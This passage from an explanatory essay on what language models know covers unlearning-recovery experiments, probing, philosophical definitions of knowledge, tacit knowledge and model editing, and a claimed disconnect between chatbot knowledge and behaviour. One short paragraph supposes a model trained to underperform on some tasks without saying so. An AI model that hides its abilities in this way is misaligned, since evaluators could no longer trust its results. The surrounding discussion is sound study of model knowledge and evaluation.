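Here Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's original weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the right answer, or 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, U(θ) would have been the same, apart from chance variation, even if the right answer had been 1949.

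Nobody can rerun history to check this, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test.

1. They choose facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them.
2. They divide the facts into five groups of 157 and retrain the model on four of the groups.
3. They test it on the fifth group, which the retraining left out.

If the model can give the fifth group's answers again after retraining, they must still have been in its weights, because the retraining can't have supplied them. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score on the fifth group divided by the original model's score on that group after the same retraining. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as the method left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

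A recovery rate of zero would be very unlikely, because the questions are multiple choice and guessing among four options gets about 25% right. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 31%, which is far below 88%.

Deeb and Roger used random birthdays for invented people to check that retraining doesn't teach the missing facts. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the fifth group after retraining on the others. They also fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then applied the three unlearning methods. Two of the methods now had recovery rates below 35%, close to guessing. So facts that a model learns late may be easier to remove, and experiments that use only such facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

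In another experiment, researchers made sure that the information was still present by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then training only the second half to stop giving some of them. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. After the researchers retrained the model on some of those birthdays, accuracy on the others rose back to 83%.

This test resembles the knowledge extractor in cryptography, since neither contains the information it recovers. But unlike an extractor, retraining changes the system, and no theorem guarantees that it will recover everything a model still contains. Deeb and Roger point out that it might fail if each fact were hidden in a different way. A high recovery rate therefore shows that information remained, but information may also remain when the rate is low.

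Whether the model knew the facts before the retraining depends on how much help we allow. The retraining adds nothing about the fifth group, so in that respect it only removes an obstacle, like turning up the lights for the man who can recognise Ming vases. But it is also a large change to the system that the model couldn't have made alone. Before the retraining, the model seems to have contained the facts without being able to use them.

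Probes don't settle such cases either, because they read a model's activity, and information can be in the weights without showing up there. With one of the three methods, probes find little, although other tests show that the model can still give the information. *K-Bench* (2026) observes that methods that intervene while the model is running, and leave its weights unchanged, may suppress its outputs without changing the underlying information. It adds that methods that do change the weights rest on the assumption that a model's answers to a set of test questions are a good enough sign of what information remains.

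A model may also fail at a task it could do. If its training led it to hold back on some tasks without saying so, its failures on those tasks would not be a sign of ignorance, just as the bank manager's wrong number was not.

### Which of these models know the fact?

Whether a model in these experiments counts as knowing a fact depends on which philosophical definition of knowledge is used. Fierro and colleagues adapt five such definitions to language models. Their survey found that philosophers were more doubtful than computer scientists that language models can know things.

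The strictest definition treats knowledge as true belief, but requires a believer to accept whatever follows from the belief. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, it follows that he is her son. So a model that gives his name no more weight than a random one as the name of her son doesn't know that she is his mother. The invented composer fails for a simpler reason, since it isn't true that he composed anything. Justified true belief, the traditional definition, also requires good grounds. If a reliable process is enough, a model that has read five biographies of each person does well and a model that has read one does badly, at least when answering questions.

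On a third view, associated with Timothy Williamson, knowledge is a basic state of mind that philosophers can't break down into belief plus something else. For a model, this might mean having the fact in some store of known facts. The biography experiments suggest that this is too simple, because a model can store a sentence without storing the fact under the person's name. A fourth definition says that knowledge is true belief that comes from intellectual virtues, such as care with evidence. None of the experiments tests for these virtues. They measure whether a model gets the answer, and only the probes give any evidence of how it does so.

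The last definition requires only that a belief lead to correct predictions most of the time on relevant matters. It comes closest to the functional test and, like that test, is incomplete until someone decides which matters are relevant. By this definition, GPT-4 knows who Tom Cruise's mother is if the relevant questions give his name and ask for hers, but it may not if half of them give her name and ask for his.

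The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim suggest a distinction that fits these results well. They grant that language models have instrumental knowledge, which consists of certain abilities, whereas people usually have worldly knowledge, which draws on a structured model of the world. Someone who pictures the Cruise family has one relationship in mind, and can use it to name the mother given the son or the son given the mother. A model that can only name the mother given the son has an ability without that structure. Paul and Yildirim think that models may recover some worldly knowledge, depending on how much their tasks require it. The shuffled biographies could be a small example, since they made it useful to attach each detail to the person.

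### One cause behind many answers

Céline Budding, also a philosopher, asks what goes on inside the model. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025), she argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, a notion that she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule or fact if the fact isn't written out anywhere in it, but a single internal cause produces all the answers that depend on the fact. Davies set three conditions:

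- The inputs and outputs must mean something, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do.
- Inputs that concern the same fact must go through a common cause inside the system.
- Those inputs must share some feature that sends them there.

Block's table fails the second condition because it has a separate entry for every wording of a question. Davies thought neural networks would fail the third. A network's activity for "coffee" differs between "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee", so there may be no single feature common to all sentences about coffee. Budding replies that a looser version of this condition is enough. Language models represent similar inputs in similar ways, and similar representations can set off the same process.

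Her evidence for a common cause comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They changed the weights in a part of the network that seemed to matter for a particular fact, so that the model said the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The model mostly gave the new answer to differently worded prompts too, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. We would expect this if the model used one stored association for many answers. If it had memorised each sentence separately, the edit would have changed only one of them.

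Budding acknowledges a weakness in this evidence. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well. So the method for locating a fact may not find where the model stores it, and the fact may be spread over several layers.

By this standard, the model that read five biographies per person plausibly has tacit knowledge of Anya's employer, because its answers about her employer all seem to go through her name, while the model that read one biography per person doesn't. The reversal curse is a mixed case, because a model can have a common cause for its answers to one group of questions but not for the wider group that a person would include. Berglund and colleagues note that Meng's edits don't work in both directions, so whatever causes the answers about Tom Cruise's mother probably doesn't cause answers about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Information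 that a probe can read doesn't count as tacit knowledge unless it also helps to produce the model's answers.

### Does what a chatbot knows guide what it does?

A chatbot can invent a reference even after explaining why nobody should do so. In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that we may credit chatbots with knowledge because their answers are often correct, but they don't use that knowledge as a basis for their own conversation. Broersen considers this disconnect fundamental and holds that more data or training won't remove it, because the technique for training language models cannot create the missing connection. Broersen uses the disconnect to explain why chatbots make things up. It also applies to ethics, where Broersen thinks the extra methods developers use to improve a chatbot's behaviour leave the disconnect in place and can make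 it worse.

Broersen deliberately uses "knowledge" in a practical sense, in which a chatbot's knowledge consists of the answers it gives. Texts contain knowledge in much the same way, without having beliefs. In this sense, GPT-4 knows who Tom Cruise's mother is because it names her when asked. A correct answer that a model never gives in 1,000 attempts presumably doesn't count as knowledge, even if a probe ranks it highly.

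In some of the experiments, a fact that a model had stated or stored did affect what it wrote about something else, which is evidence against a complete disconnect. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, a model that had just written "October" nearly always answered correctly whether the month was even. After the kind of edit that Meng and colleagues used changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model wrote that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

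But these are connections between statements, while Broersen's more troubling examples concern conduct, such as whether a model follows a rule against inventing references. The same method could test this. Researchers could edit a model to change its answers about when inventing a reference is acceptable, then count how often it invents one in ordinary conversations. If the count didn't change, Broersen would have good evidence that the rule plays no part in the model's behaviour.
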